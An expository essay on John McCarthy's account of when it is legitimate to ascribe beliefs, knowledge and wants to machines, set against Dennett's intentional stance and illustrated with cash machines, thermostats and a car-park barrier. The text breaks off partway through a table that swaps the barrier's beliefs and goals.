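# When it is legitimate to say that a machine believes, knows or wants something

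## McCarthy's proposal and the question it answers

People often describe machines in words that they otherwise keep for people. A customer whose cash machine doesn't pay out may say that it thinks she hasn't enough money in her account, because it doesn't yet know about the deposit she made this morning. This explanation is quite good, because she can tell from it that the balance is out of date and that she should wait and try again. She may also shout that the machine hates her, but that doesn't explain why it didn't pay out or help her decide what to do.

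Both remarks are cases of anthropomorphism, the ascription of human characteristics to things that aren't human. Someone who rejects anthropomorphism outright has to reject both remarks, and the philosopher John Searle did hold that mental qualities don't belong to machines at all. Someone who thinks it a harmless figure of speech has no reason to prefer the first remark to the second. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted a way to tell them apart. He worked in artificial intelligence, a field he "had done much to create", as Johnson wrote in *Thinking About Thinking* (1984). The cash machine example comes from McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular article he drafted for *Psychology Today*. His rule of thumb in the article is that anthropomorphism is a good idea when it expresses something that one can't express as conveniently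 in another way.

The popular article is based on a more technical one, McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). A partial draft from 1976, with the same title, already contains its two main definitions word for word. Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory issued the full text as a memo in March 1979, and the paper came out that year in *Philosophical Perspectives in Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by Martin Ringle.

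McCarthy had practical reasons for writing the paper. People who design intelligent programs and then look at them from the outside need to know when a particular mental word applies. He asked, for example, when someone could rightly complain that a machine knows they want a reservation to Boston and can supply one, but won't. Programs must apply such words too. A program that plans trips has to work out which travel agent or airline computer has which piece of information, so it must ascribe knowledge to them. McCarthy therefore thought that programmers would eventually have to write down the conditions for using a word like "knows". He regretted that his presentation was still informal.

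### Legitimate, useful and logically required

McCarthy's opening sentence is about ascribing beliefs, knowledge, free will, intentions, consciousness, abilities and wants to machines, which means saying that machines have them. McCarthy writes that such an ascription is legitimate when it "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". An ascription is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or helps us repair or improve it.

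An ascription can meet one of these conditions without the other. McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, though nobody needs them to understand how a thermostat works. An ascription can also be useful without being legitimate. A driver who tells herself that her car hates the cold, and warms up the engine on winter mornings, has a helpful rule, but "hates" conveys almost none of the information about the car that it would convey about a colleague.

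McCarthy's third notion is logical requirement. He writes that ascribing mental qualities is "perhaps never *logically required* even for humans". If we had a program's complete listing, we could in principle find out what the program would do in any environment by simulating the program and environment together, without using the concept of belief.

The words "even for humans" matter a good deal. A common complaint against mental talk about machines is that the machine is only executing instructions, so that a full account of it would leave the beliefs out. If McCarthy is right, a full enough account of a person might leave them out as well, and we don't usually conclude that people have no beliefs. The complaint therefore doesn't show that an ascription is illegitimate. (Nor, of course, does answering the complaint show that any given ascription is legitimate.)

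McCarthy changed his account of when mental qualities may be required in practice. In the 1976 draft he wrote that a practical theory of how machines or humans behave may need mental qualities, or qualities isomorphic to them, which have the same structure under other names. In the 1979 version, we may need them to express reasonably briefly what we actually know about the state of a machine in a particular situation. This later claim is more modest and easier to check. The customer at the cash machine knows a few facts about that machine, though she has no theory of cash machines, and "it doesn't know about the deposit" is a short way to put those facts together.

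McCarthy adds that ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely. This is awkward, because we can best check an ascription in the cases where we least need it.

### What the three words mean

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. This needn't involve doubt or reflection. Ordinary adults believe that they have heads, for example, but seldom think about it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) write in *Belief* that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true.

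Wanting is harder to define. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether states as different as craving gin and preferring mangoes to peaches are one kind of state or many. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets out a serviceable way to tell wants from beliefs. A belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it.

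Explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. If she lacked either the belief or the desire, the walk would make no sense. The general assumption is that a system does what it thinks will achieve its goals, which McCarthy calls the principle of rationality. The principle doesn't require the goals themselves to be rational.

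*The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* uses an example to show how little we need to commit ourselves to when we ascribe a want. Someone says that the dog wants to go out. The sentence is informative because it is connected with the dog's behavior, with predictions about what it will do, and with the state of its nervous system, and because it corresponds to what we would mean if we said the same of a person. But it isn't shorthand for a particular behavior, since there are many ways of telling that a dog wants to go out. It also isn't a specific prediction, and we know too little about dogs' nervous systems for it to be an abbreviated report on one. The speaker has not claimed that the dog can think "I want to go out", or even that it knows it is a dog.

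Knowledge is stricter than belief, because a person can only know what is true, and philosophers usually ask for more than truth, such as good grounds. McCarthy never defines knowledge, and his paper's glossary of mental qualities has no entry for it, though it covers intentions, free will, understanding and creativity. In his examples, to say that a machine knows something seems to mean that it has correct information and can act on it. Being able to act on the information is essential, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He imagines a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. The sheik in a sense possesses the information in it, but he can't use it to decide anything.

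Given these meanings, the remark about the cash machine ascribes to the machine the false belief that the account holds too little money, and explains that belief by a gap in its knowledge.

### One quality at a time

McCarthy ascribes mental qualities to machines separately, as far as possible, "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind". He does so because the machines of his day had what he called "rather varied little minds". Only a few mental qualities could legitimately be ascribed to them, and these differed from machine to machine. A single yes or no to the usual question of whether machines can think, or have minds, would hide these differences. Most problem-solving machines seemed to him to have beliefs. Hardly any had beliefs about their own beliefs, though a program would need them to reason about what it doesn't know and where to find it out. He thought love and hate were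 unnecessary for intelligent behaviour but probably programmable. Humour and the appreciation of beauty seemed much harder to program.

Under this policy, McCarthy is willing to ascribe some mental quality even to primitive machines, but he wants conservative criteria for each particular quality. The policy also leads him to dismiss any objection that a machine has no mental qualities at all unless it does some further thing X. He says he "will not even try" to meet such objections.

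McCarthy gives no argument for this refusal, and a critic could fairly press the point, because some mental qualities do seem to come in groups. Dennett notes that a man's standing under a tree is a sign that he believes it is raining only if he also wants to stay dry, and to check whether he wants that, we have to assume something about his beliefs. McCarthy partly concedes this later in the paper, where he allows that beliefs and goals may need to be treated together. So "separately" can't mean that each quality stands entirely alone. He can still claim that the groups are small, which seems enough for his purpose. If we infer a belief from a cash machine's behaviour, we may also have to ascribe a goal to it, such as paying out only what the account covers, but we don't have to ascribe unrelated qualities such as a sense of humour.

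McCarthy's opening list includes consciousness. He treats awareness as belief in certain sentences, and self-awareness as belief in sentences about oneself. He expects there to be many kinds of self-awareness, and a program that keeps track of its own location, or of what it can and can't do, would have some of them. Self-awareness in this sense depends on what information a system has about itself. But many people who ask whether a machine is conscious want to know whether there is anything it feels like to be that machine. The sameness-of-information test doesn't address that question, and we can say the cash machine believes the account is short without taking a view on it. Dennett also separates belief from consciousness, writing that it is much easier to decide whether beliefs and desires will serve to explain and predict a machine than to decide whether it is conscious or morally responsible.

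### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's 1971 paper is the closest to McCarthy's, and McCarthy adopted its vocabulary. Dennett distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do, using a chess-playing computer as his main example.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the effects of the electrical input through the circuits to the printed move. Dennett calls that a pointless labour, though it would work in principle. In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that nothing will happen when you type because the machine isn't plugged in.

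Someone who takes the design stance relies on what a thing's parts are for and ignores what the thing is made of. Anyone who knows the chess program can work out its reply by following its instructions, if the machine is working properly. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, illustrates this with an example he credits to Dennett. A motel guest sets the alarm clock and relies on it to wake him, without finding out whether it keeps time by a balance wheel, a quartz crystal or the frequency of the mains.

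The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good. The opponent works out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the computer's information about the position, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett considers it "a small step" to describe that information as the computer's beliefs and the goals as its desires. Predictions made this way fail wherever the program has a weakness that a rational player wouldn't have. But the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had little else to rely on.

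A person can switch stances to suit the task. In Dennett's example of a chess computer, an opponent takes the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance. Similarly, an engineer who has opened a cash machine would look at its circuitry, while a customer asks what the machine wants from her before it will give her cash. McCarthy thought the intentional stance most useful where it is the only way to express what we know about a system.

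Dennett considers the choice of stance a pragmatic decision, "not intrinsically right or wrong". He doesn't claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. We could call them belief-analogues instead and make the same predictions. In McCarthy's terms, Dennett is arguing that ascribing beliefs is useful. He doesn't need to address whether a given ascription is also legitimate.

McCarthy thought that he and Dennett had very similar views on why one would ascribe mental qualities to machines. The difference, as he saw it, was that Dennett had defended the general proposition that one may do so, while he wanted criteria for ascribing a particular quality to a particular machine. This led them to disagree about chess programs, which McCarthy suspected Dennett of crediting with more than they had. He said that the programs' beliefs almost always concerned particular positions, and that they believed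 almost no general propositions about chess. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn and that White may be able to cramp him by putting pressure on it. McCarthy attributed many of the programs' weaknesses to this. An opponent who assumes rational play and lowers his estimate as flaws appear may eventually find the flaws, but asking first which beliefs the program can have shows him where to look for them.

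McCarthy and Dennett also differed over logic. Dennett's example is a mouse that sees a cat to its left and goes right. He lets us say either that the mouse believes a principle of logic or only that it follows one, since the prediction is the same. McCarthy disagreed. Many programs used modus ponens, the rule for inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B". In his view, to believe the rule a program would need a language for forming sentences about sentences, and would have to be able to reason about its own capacity to use new facts. Those programs couldn't do that, so he would say they used modus ponens but didn't believe it.

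## What the ascription has to tell you

McCarthy's test of legitimacy depends on the word "information", which his 1976 drafts of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* don't explain. By March 1979 he had added a short passage explaining it. He writes that we ascribe mental qualities for the same reason we ascribe any others, to express the information we have about a machine and its current state. Having information requires a "space of possibilities", whether or not anyone has described them. An ascription must therefore distinguish the machine's present state from some alternative. The alternatives McCarthy mentions are the machine's own past or future states, the state it would be in under other conditions, and the states of other machines.

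Saying that a cash machine doesn't know about this morning's deposit is clearly informative. It distinguishes the machine's present state from its state tomorrow, when the bank will have updated the balance, and from the state it would be in now if the customer had made the deposit last week. Perhaps it also distinguishes this machine from a newer one across the street that gets its balances at once. "It hates me" is much less informative. If the customer says it whenever the machine refuses to pay, it only distinguishes refusals from payments, and she can already tell those apart by whether she gets her money.

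We can put numbers on this idea with the measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, though McCarthy doesn't use it. In Shannon's measure, a report that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely reports carry more. Suppose that 25% of the time a heating controller believes the room is too cold, 50% of the time it believes the room is all right, and 25% of the time it believes the room is too hot. Each of the "too cold" and "too hot" reports then carries 2 bits, and an "all right" report carries 1 bit. The average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits per report.

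Suppose the controller also always wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Someone who already knows this gets 0 bits about the controller's changes from hearing it again. But if half the controllers in the building want 20 degrees and the other half want 18, learning which this one wants gives 1 bit. So an ascription can be useless for following one machine from hour to hour and still be informative when we compare that machine with others.

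However, an engineer could get the same 1.5 bits per report by reading the position of a switch inside the controller, without mentioning belief. McCarthy therefore needs some reason to talk about beliefs beyond the amount of information conveyed.

### Six reasons, even with the full program

McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing and could in principle simulate it, which is when ascribing them seems least necessary.

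1. We may know the program without knowing what state it is in, because we usually can't observe the state directly. Beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express the facts we can get.
2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may not know enough about the program's surroundings to set one up. We may be able to predict the effects of a belief without using a computer at all.
3. We may be able to derive general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would give us. An example would be that a cash machine never pays out more than it believes the account holds.
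4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the listing.
5. The beliefs and goals are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. Someone can diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then look at the program only closely enough to find how it represents that belief and what caused it.
6. A difference in beliefs may be the best way to express how this program differs from another one, real or hypothetical.

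The 1976 drafts have only the first five. McCarthy added the comparison between programs in the same period as the passage on information. The comparison fits the idea that an ascription may distinguish one machine from others.

McCarthy illustrates the point about slow simulation with an extreme thought experiment set in Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell turns on or off according to a simple rule about its eight neighbours, and patterns of cells can form self-reproducing computers. McCarthy imagines a population of these computers, which he calls Life robots, with programs for studying their world and for competing and cooperating with each other. Unlike any human scientist, they can know the whole physics of their world and have a complete record of its initial state. But a robot that simulates its world does so more slowly than the world runs, so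 its simulation never even reaches the present.

Even a cleverer method of calculation couldn't solve this for every pattern, because a robot could use the method to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy concludes that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots and predict their actions by the principle of rationality, but he admits that he has no idea how to prove this. The argument about self-prediction leaves open whether beliefs and purposes are the partial shortcut that works, or whether the robots might manage with some other simplified description.

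Beliefs and goals also predict behaviour less completely than the other simplifications that computer scientists use. A programmer who writes in a high-level language can ignore the circuits entirely, because the values of the program's variables determine what the program will do. But McCarthy says that when we ascribe a mental structure to people, or goals to a society, we always get a "highly incomplete" system. We can't fully predict behaviour from it, even if the underlying physical process is deterministic.

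McCarthy calls all six reasons epistemological, because they come from limits on what we can find out, predict and generalise. They make a good case that ascribing beliefs to programs is useful, but not that it is legitimate in his sense. Someone who talked about "belief-analogues", as Dennett allows, would have all six advantages and could still deny that the program has beliefs as people do.

### What an observer can find out

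The six reasons rest on a distinction McCarthy had drawn with Patrick Hayes of the University of Edinburgh. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1980, first published in 1969), they call a representation metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. Their example is a gas, which physicists represent as a very large number of moving particles. This representation is essential for deriving the general properties of gases, but nobody ever determines the position and velocity of even one molecule in a particular sample. We express what we know about the sample as its pressure and temperature.

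A representation is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine if they can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. A list of particles is not adequate for facts such as "John is at home" or "dogs chase cats". Ordinary language is, since people tell each other such facts all the time. But it isn't adequate for everything we know. McCarthy and Hayes point out that people can recognise a particular face without being able to say how they do it.

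A program's listing and a full record of its memory together give a complete description, like the list of particles. The customer at the cash machine couldn't supply any of these details, but she can say what the machine doesn't know. McCarthy suggests in a note that one might summarise his 1979 paper as the claim that an epistemologically adequate representation of facts about machines, especially future intelligent machines, needs mental concepts.

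Since adequacy depends on the observer, so does this need. An engineer with a printout of the machine's memory may not need the word "believes" even when the customer does. McCarthy seems to accept this. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* calls for a language to express what we can actually learn about a person's or machine's state of mind, and not just what we might learn if we had better access to the person's nervous system or the machine's design.

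The same article has an example of a user in this position. *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (McCarthy 1983) sets out a plan to elaborate the thermostat until it is hard to describe what we know about it without mental terms. The article accordingly imagines a system that knows what temperature and humidity each member of a family prefers, detects who is in the room, and works out a compromise that may take account of social rank. The user hasn't read the technical appendix that gives the details. If he finds the room uncomfortable, he may suspect that the system is trying to do the right thing but has a stuck valve. He may also suspect that it regards Grandpa as more important and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in, that it has confused the user with Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what the user likes.

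These four hypotheses divide up the system's possible states in a way the user can act on. He can have the valve checked, or tell the system that Grandpa is out. An engineer could restate the hypotheses about Grandpa and the forgotten preference in terms of stored tables and sensor readings, but only by knowing how this particular system stores things. The user doesn't know that, but even a child could understand the versions in mental terms.

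### Three readings of "the same information"

An ascription can be informative about a machine and still fail McCarthy's test, which requires it to express the *same* information about the machine as about a person. He doesn't explain "same". It could mean the same amount of information, the same content, or the same pattern of connections with other facts.

An ascription to a machine doesn't have to give the same amount of information as the same ascription to a person. In the example above, hearing that the controller believes the room is too cold gives 2 bits. If a woman who keeps a warm house believes this of her own room only a tenth of the time, hearing that she believes it gives about 3.3 bits. It would be absurd to call the ascription to the controller illegitimate because of this difference, since the two amounts could be made to match by turning down her heating, which would change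 nothing about the controller.

McCarthy is more naturally read as meaning that the two beliefs have the same content, though he can't mean exactly the same. The woman and the controller both believe that the room is too cold, so we say the same thing about both. But McCarthy sees no need to say that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's. The woman does have the concept, and can also think that the soup is too cold.

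McCarthy's view of language suggests that we can't expect an exact match even between two people. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he describes a thought as a node in a huge private network, where each node gets its meaning from its links to others. To communicate a thought fully, we would ordinarily have to communicate everything the thinker has experienced, so we translate it into public language, which is always approximate. Ascribing thoughts to others is approximate too, because nobody can fit the whole network into one sentence.

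If a rough match is enough, though, the content reading attributes beliefs to too many things. A note with the words "The room is too cold" has roughly the right content, but nobody thinks the note believes it. McCarthy comes close to this problem when he suggests that a trip-planning program might ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books. The word "passive" is needed because a book doesn't do anything with what is printed in it.

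The remaining reading is that the ascription tells you about a pattern of connections, and McCarthy's example of the dog supports it. "The dog wants to go out" is connected with many facts about the dog rather than standing for a single one, and we can spell out the pattern ourselves. A long morning indoors, for example, tends to cause the want. Together with the dog's beliefs, the want makes the dog go to the door it thinks is the way out. It also leads to scratching, whining or fetching a leash, which have little in common except that they tend to get the dog outside, and it normally stops once the dog is there. A person who wants to go out will probably open the door herself, but her want has the same sort of causes and effects.

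In the 1983 article, McCarthy claims only that the sentence about the dog corresponds "in an informative way with similar statements about people". This is weaker than claiming that the sentences express the same information, since two patterns can correspond in some places and not in others. He had already thought about where the correspondence might fail for dogs.

McCarthy (1981), in *The Minds of Dogs*, proposes an experiment with four dog houses, each with a light and a heater that a dog can work with its foot or nose. The dog has learned to turn the heater on when told to. The switches don't always have the same effect, so the dog has to keep trying until it gets the result. This is meant to ensure that it has learned to achieve something and not just to make a certain movement. One house has a cushion, and the dog likes cushions. It also prefers a heated house in cold weather. If the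 house with the cushion gets cold while the dog is lying there, will it turn on the heater or go to a house that is already warm?

A person who wanted to be warm and knew how to work the heater would almost certainly turn it on. McCarthy thought that an animal might prefer something and yet not take the steps to get it, even steps it can learn to take on command. If the dog gave up its cushion and walked to the warm house, we would surely still say it wanted to be warm. But we would expect the dog to do less to satisfy that want than a person would.

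Connections may also be missing because something has broken. McCarthy considers a thermostat after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He still wants to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since that might help someone repair it. The relevant pattern must therefore be the one the state has when the system is working.

The pattern reading fits McCarthy's examples better than the other two readings. Its drawback is that it makes sameness a matter of degree, so we need to know which connections can be missing while the ascription remains legitimate.

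### Shivering, coats and complaints

The difficulty is worst in a very simple case. If we hear that someone in the next room believes it is cold, we expect her to shiver, fetch a coat and complain, but we expect none of this from a heating controller said to believe the same thing. The ascription seems to tell us much less about the controller than about the woman, because it rules out fewer possibilities. A machine like this would then fail the test, although McCarthy wanted it to pass.

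A defender of McCarthy can reply that the surplus comes from what we already know about people, not from the ascription. Imagine the woman is in a warm office, on the phone to a friend in Helsinki. She believes it is cold in Helsinki, but she doesn't shiver or put on a coat. Shivering is an effect of being cold, and her belief has little to do with it. We expect her to fetch a coat only if we also assume she is in the cold place, wants to be warmer and has a coat. We expect her to complain only if there is someone to complain to and she isn't too polite.

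Without these assumptions, we can infer from her belief only that she will tend to act in whatever way would serve her goals if it were cold. We can say the same of the controller. Its goal is to keep the room at a certain temperature, and turning on the heat would serve that goal if the room were cold.

McCarthy's account of information supports this reply. An ascription has to distinguish the present state of a system from its alternatives, so the right comparison holds fixed everything else we know about the system. We should ask how our expectations of the woman change when we learn that she believes it is cold rather than warm, and then ask the same about the controller. This comparison leaves out the differences between their bodies and wardrobes, which were there before we heard about any beliefs.

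People do seem able to leave the surplus out. McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if you put the control on a cold window sill, it will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. Readers learn where not to put the control, presumably without attributing feelings to the blanket. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have left out the quotation marks. But this is only one example, and a blanket is hard to mistake for a person.

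The reply works less well for some other expectations. If the woman believes that it is cold outside, we expect her to realise that the pipes may freeze, to say no if someone asks her whether it is warm, and to change her mind if she finds out that the thermometer is broken. None of this depends on her having a body that shivers. We could still attribute these expectations to background knowledge, because people have many other beliefs and can reason about them. But a critic could say that drawing conclusions and responding to evidence are part of believing, so a state that leads to neither isn't a belief.

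McCarthy dismisses objections to a machine's having any mental qualities, but he can't dismiss this critic in the same way. She proposes a stricter criterion for one particular quality, and he wants to be conservative about the criteria for particular qualities.

To leave out the surplus, a listener also has to know enough about the machine to see which of her usual expectations don't apply. This is easy with a heating controller. But ascriptions are most useful when we know little about a system's structure, and then the listener may have only her knowledge of people to rely on. He does warn that we must not ascribe properties that a particular machine doesn't have, and that we "can easily fool ourselves when there is something we want to believe". A careful speaker could reduce the risk by mentioning the expectations that fail, for example by saying that the cash machine believes the account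 is short of money but can't respond to argument.

McCarthy doesn't say how to separate the information in an ascription from what the listener already knows. He also doesn't say how to measure information, how much of the human pattern a machine must share, or whose expectations count. The passage he added by 1979 explains how an ascription can be informative about a machine, but he never connects it with the comparison to a person.

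McCarthy may have thought that asking for more precision was a mistake. In a letter to A. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Exeter who had sent him a critical paper, McCarthy (1982) wrote that ascribing mental qualities to ourselves, other people or machines needs only the kind of probabilistic evidence that any scientific claim needs. He thought Narayanan was searching in vain for philosophical certainty. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts whether we can ever have enough evidence that a machine believes something. But it doesn't help with the word "same", because we can't collect evidence that the information is the same until we know what would count as the same.

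In the same letter, McCarthy complained that Narayanan hadn't dealt with any of the issues in his paper beyond its first sentence, which contains the test. McCarthy evidently relied mainly on the rest of the paper, especially its criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once.

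## Writing down a set of beliefs and criticising it

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* proposes writing down a rule that gives all of a machine's beliefs in each of its states, and then criticising the rule as a whole. A car-park barrier is simple enough for us to do this completely. Suppose the car park has 100 spaces. Sensors at the entrance and exit send the barrier a signal whenever a car drives past. The barrier adds 1 to its count for each car that enters and subtracts 1 for each car that leaves. It lifts for a waiting car if the count is below 100, and otherwise stays down.

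To state the beliefs, we first need a language, which McCarthy calls L. For the barrier, two sentences are enough, "The car park is full" and "There is a free space". The barrier needn't contain these sentences or any others. McCarthy says that we choose L for our own convenience, and that this lets us talk about the beliefs of dogs and corporations without assuming that they use English. Someone writing in English could even state the beliefs in French.

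Next we write a belief predicate, B(s,p), which says for each state s and each sentence p whether the machine believes p in that state:

- B(s, "The car park is full") is true when the count is 100.
- B(s, "There is a free space") is true when the count is below 100.

McCarthy treats goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...". The barrier's goal is that waiting cars should get in when there is a free space and stay out when the car park is full.

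Now suppose that 100 cars are inside and one leaves while the exit sensor is dirty. The barrier gets no signal, so the count stays at 100 although only 99 cars are inside. According to B, the barrier falsely believes that the car park is full. A driver who hears this can work out that the barrier will lift for her once the sensor detects another car leaving, but that the car park will hold at most 99 cars until someone corrects the count.

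### Why McCarthy gives no general definition of belief

The predicate B is what McCarthy calls a first-order structural definition. It is structural because it defines beliefs by the machine's state, and first-order because it applies to ordinary items such as states and sentences. It is ad hoc because it works only for this kind of barrier. Another manufacturer's barrier might count free spaces downwards and so believe the car park is full when its count is 0.

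A general first-order definition of belief would be a single predicate B(W,M,s,p) that is true exactly when machine M in world W believes p in state s, for any machine and any world. McCarthy thinks no such definition is possible. He offers no proof, but his reply to the philosopher Donald Davidson suggests a reason. Davidson had argued in 1973 that we couldn't define the mental qualities of an artificial man physically, even if we knew every detail of his construction. McCarthy points out that engineers can build the same information-processing system from relays, neurons or electronic gates, so there is no reason to expect the states in which these systems believe something to share any physical feature. He takes Davidson's arguments to show that mental qualities have no first-order structural definitions, but he doesn't think they apply to second-order ones.

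A second-order definition of belief gives the conditions a belief predicate must meet, without supplying a particular predicate. McCarthy writes it as β(W,M,B), which is true when B is a "good" notion of belief for machine M in world W. By "good" he means that B ascribes the beliefs we would expect M to have. Those beliefs needn't be true, so our predicate can be good even though it ascribes a false belief to the barrier when the sensor is dirty.

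McCarthy suspected that this distinction lay behind a good deal of philosophy. He thought there should be a theorem of logic showing that some second-order definitions can't be reduced to first-order ones. He also conjectured that many informal arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics are sketches of arguments that these concepts need second-order or higher definitions. He didn't prove either claim.

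### Structure instead of behaviour

A behavioural definition would rely on what the barrier does or would do. For example, the barrier might count as believing the car park is full if it would stay down for a waiting car. Many philosophers favour such definitions, and McCarthy grants that they are cautious, since they don't assume internal states that nobody can observe. But one mental quality can stop another from showing in behaviour, as when, in McCarthy's example, he thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to tell you.

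Suppose, similarly, that a fire alarm keeps the car park barrier up whatever the count. By the behavioural definition, the barrier has stopped believing that the car park is full, though its count is still 100 and it will turn cars away again once the alarm stops. We could add exceptions to the definition for fire alarms and then for jammed motors. McCarthy accepts that such repairs can deal with particular difficulties, but he thinks "an impression of vagueness remains".

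He also imagines a determined behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer. The behaviourist would fail if he tried to define each of its qualities by behaviour. He would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and input-output all together, and then compare the predictions with experiment.

McCarthy's "clincher" is that programmers build mental qualities into a program to get a desired behaviour, but they could have got the same behaviour in other ways, and the program doesn't always produce it. So the behaviour can't define the quality.

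McCarthy found support in the work of the logician Rudolf Carnap. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) says we can find out whether a car can reach a certain acceleration by driving it and watching, or by studying the motor and calculating. He then imagines a robot that answers yes or no, or abstains, when asked whether a word applies to an object in front of it or to a description on a punched card. An investigator with the robot's blueprint could calculate its answers, even about things she could never show it, such as unicorns. Carnap concludes that calculating from the blueprint is more powerful than watching behaviour, because it can give a general answer. McCarthy quotes this conclusion from the 1956 edition of Carnap's book *Meaning and Necessity*.

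Carnap is only partly a forerunner. He uses the blueprint to discover how the robot is disposed to answer, but what a word means to the robot still consists in those dispositions, whereas McCarthy makes belief itself depend on the machine's state. For the second-order part of his proposal, McCarthy names as a forerunner the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1970 proposed what McCarthy considered second-order definitions of psychological properties.

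### The seven criteria

McCarthy gives seven criteria for judging a belief predicate. He writes Bel(s) for the set of sentences that the machine believes in state s.

1. **Obvious consequences.** Bel(s) should contain sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members. If we say the barrier believes that there are 100 spaces and that 100 cars are inside, we should also say it believes that the car park is full.
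2. **Reasonable change.** New beliefs should follow logically or plausibly from old ones, or come in as communications or observations. An observation, for McCarthy, is a belief about the machine's surroundings that rests on signals from its input lines. The set also shouldn't change too rapidly. The barrier comes to believe that the car park is full when the entrance sensor signals the hundredth car.
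3. **Consistency.** The beliefs should be as consistent as possible. Logicians treat consistency as all or nothing, but McCarthy expects that we will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people, and hopes at least for areas of consistency. The barrier never believes both of its sentences at once.
4. **Rational action.** The machine's behaviour should fit the principle of rationality, and a predicate is better the more behaviour it accounts for in this way. McCarthy would also like changes in the machine's internal state to count as changes in belief, as far as this is reasonable.
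5. **Sincere communication.** If the machine makes assertions, they should be among its beliefs, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. Ideally its communications should also further its goals. A barrier with a sign that lights up "FULL" at a count of 100 meets this criterion, and the sign helps to keep cars out.
6. **Introspective beliefs.** Sometimes we will want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own knowledge or wants. The ordinary barrier has none. But if a newer model could detect a dead sensor and ask an attendant to count the cars, we might say it believes that it doesn't know how many cars are inside.
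7. **Economy.** We should ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state, and they should change as little as possible. There is no reason to give the barrier an opinion about the weather. McCarthy also prefers a predicate that applies to a family of machines to one that applies to a single machine.

These criteria can conflict. A predicate with only our two sentences is more economical than one that also includes "There are 42 cars inside" and a similar sentence for every other number. But when the count goes from 41 to 42, the barrier's state changes and the two-sentence predicate shows no change in belief. Under McCarthy's precise version of economy, the smaller of two predicates is better only if it accounts for all the state changes and outputs that the larger one does. The two-sentence predicate doesn't, so economy doesn't settle the choice.

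McCarthy gives no weights for such cases. He admits the criteria are vague and wants them to stay somewhat vague, because we want to ascribe belief in a family of cases. He says the vagueness would be bad if it allowed widely different ascriptions of belief to the same machine.

### Settling a single belief

The criteria apply to a whole set of beliefs, but a driver at the barrier wants to know about one. McCarthy's answer is that a system believes p in state s if all "reasonably good" predicates say so. We can write this as a formula:

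M believes p in state s if and only if, for every B, β(W,M,B) implies B(s,p).

This definition gives an answer for any world, machine, state and sentence, as would the general definition that McCarthy thought impossible. But it is second-order, because the B in "for every B" ranges over predicates.

Suppose the count is 42 and we consider two predicates reasonably good. The first ascribes only "There is a free space", and the second also ascribes "There are 42 cars inside". Both ascribe the free space, so the barrier believes that there is one. But we can't say without qualification that it believes 42 cars are inside, because only the second predicate ascribes that. If we then decide that the first predicate isn't good enough, because it ignores most changes in the count, we can say that the barrier believes 42 cars are inside too. The slightly odd result is that the stricter we are about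 which predicates are good, the more beliefs the machine is likely to have, because fewer predicates have to agree.

Our criteria can't be so strict that no predicate meets them. McCarthy warns that a second-order definition can't guarantee that any predicate meets its criteria, or that only one does. Taken literally, the formula would ascribe belief in every sentence in L to a machine with no good predicate, since there would be no good predicate to exclude any of them. We should therefore add the condition that at least one good predicate exists.

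### Swapping the beliefs and the goals

The vagueness McCarthy worried about would matter most if a completely different set of beliefs fitted the barrier just as well. We can easily construct a candidate by swapping the barrier's two beliefs and swapping its goals to match.

| Count | What the barrier does | Original reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | Lifts for a waiting car | Believes there is a free space, and wants cars to come in when there is one | Believes the car park is full, and wants cars to come in when it is full |
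| 100 | Stays down | Believes the car park is full, and wants cars to stay out when it is full | Believes there is a free space, and wants cars to stay out when there is one |

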